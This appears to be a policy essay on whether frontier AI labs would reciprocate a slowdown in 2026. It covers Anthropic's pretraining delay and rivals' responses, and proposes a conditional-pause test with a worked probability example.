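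Employees could act before their companies do. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a public pledge to stop capabilities work for at least a set number of months. The pledge would take effect only if enough people at every frontier lab signed it, so someone willing to stop if others did could sign without having to stop alone. Signing would still carry some risk, because employers could see who had signed.

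### What labs and governments did in 2026

There was much discussion of slowing down in 2026, and some labs slowed parts of their work. Cases in which one lab slowed because another had are much harder to find.

Hassabis and Amodei both said in January that they would prefer to slow down, but no pause followed. The next month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if its safeguards fell behind.

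In July, AI company employees signed a letter asking Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing frontier development. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which opposes a pause, says thousands of employees signed. In September, Fudenberg and Koh put the number at more than 1,300 and described the signers as computer scientists. The signers asked the government to act but didn't promise to stop work themselves. The letter showed that many insiders wanted a slowdown, but it didn't create a pause that other labs could respond to.

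OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and it released the model anyway. No general pause followed, but OpenAI had paused to deal with its own problem and hadn't offered to keep pausing if others joined, so this is weak evidence of how rivals would respond to such an offer.

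Amodei's September essay appealed more directly to rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably, but also that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. Hassabis voiced support too, but The Tribune reports that he had stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August. If so, his support didn't commit Google to anything.

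OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators was the one clear act of reciprocity the essay prompted. Both companies have let evaluators in, but neither has given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets, according to thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This is good evidence that a lab will copy a rival's burdensome safety practice, but the commitment OpenAI promised to match was to allow inspection, not to slow down.

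Trump and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected the call for a slowdown. Companies also kept releasing new models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in the same period. Work on these models must have begun too early for their release to be a response to Amodei's essay or to OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

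The White House accord of 29 September spread some safety practices more widely. Amodei says it advocated measures similar to the use of embedded evaluators across the industry. But a company could honour it in full and still train its next model as fast as before.

The dialogue between the United States and China didn't limit speed either, and neither country announced a slowdown as part of it. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the security company Gladstone AI, expect the two countries to go further only after a deadly accident. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it, and says nobody yet has the technology to confidently verify that China has stopped.

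The Free Beacon doubts that a treaty would work even if both countries signed. It points out that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and it credits American protection, not the treaty, with persuading most allies not to acquire their own. But four countries in more than half a century is a fairly slow spread, and the allies' restraint shows that states will hold back if given a good enough reason.

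### Anthropic delays its next model

The closest thing to Irving's proposal came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if security and alignment haven't improved enough. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, but is continuing small-scale research. Freedom Bunker, which reposts other outlets' articles, adds that Anthropic has paused new general releases of frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

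Anthropic is testing a rule that it must wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to improve the next generation, except for safety work. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, to keep AI from building its own successors without human involvement.

La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as writing that no incident prompted the delay. That makes it more of a voluntary sacrifice than OpenAI's summer pause. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

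Still, how long Anthropic delays depends on its own safety work, not on what OpenAI or Google does, so this isn't a conditional pause. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. By early December no rival had announced a matching delay, but rivals had had only a few days to respond, and Anthropic hadn't promised them anything in return. Google's four releases all came before the announcement, so they can't have been a response to it.

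Amodei has also become less clear about what he would accept. In January he said he would prefer a pause that everyone joined. In November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if everyone paused. thezvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. This matters because a rival can't reciprocate without knowing what Amodei wants. He might be willing to slow down by a year if rivals did too, but still prefer racing to stopping for twenty years.

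### A test that could give an answer

To find out whether its rivals would reciprocate, a lab would have to make them a conditional offer. It would pause work that it needs to stay competitive, such as all training runs above a certain size, and let outside evaluators confirm the pause. It would also say in advance which rivals had to follow, what they had to stop, and by what date, and promise to continue the pause only if they did.

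The deadline has to leave rivals enough time to respond. Within days, a lab can delay a training run it hasn't started, but its board may need weeks to approve stopping one that is under way. If the offer expired after two weeks, a refusal would mostly reflect how slowly large companies make decisions. Three months would be a fairer test, though the pausing lab would lose more by waiting that long.

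Researchers would then need to look at training rather than releases. Evaluators could compare the computing power each rival used for frontier training with the amount it had planned before the offer. They would also have to allow for other causes of a slowdown. If an AI system caused a serious accident during the test, every lab might slow down, and nobody could tell whether the offer had persuaded them.

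If one developer slowed first, a rival's decision to follow would be much stronger evidence about its willingness to reciprocate than a failure to follow. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival is willing. A willing rival has a 60 per cent chance of following within three months, and an unwilling one has a 5 per cent chance of following for some other reason. If the rival follows in that time, the probability that it was willing rises to 92 per cent. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 30 per cent, because a willing rival might have doubted the offer or moved too slowly. A second offer with better verification would help to distinguish a rival that didn't trust the first one from a rival that wants to race.

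Anthropic could use its current delay to test whether rivals would slow down too. Before January, it could tell OpenAI and Google that it will wait another three months if they also postpone their next large training runs.
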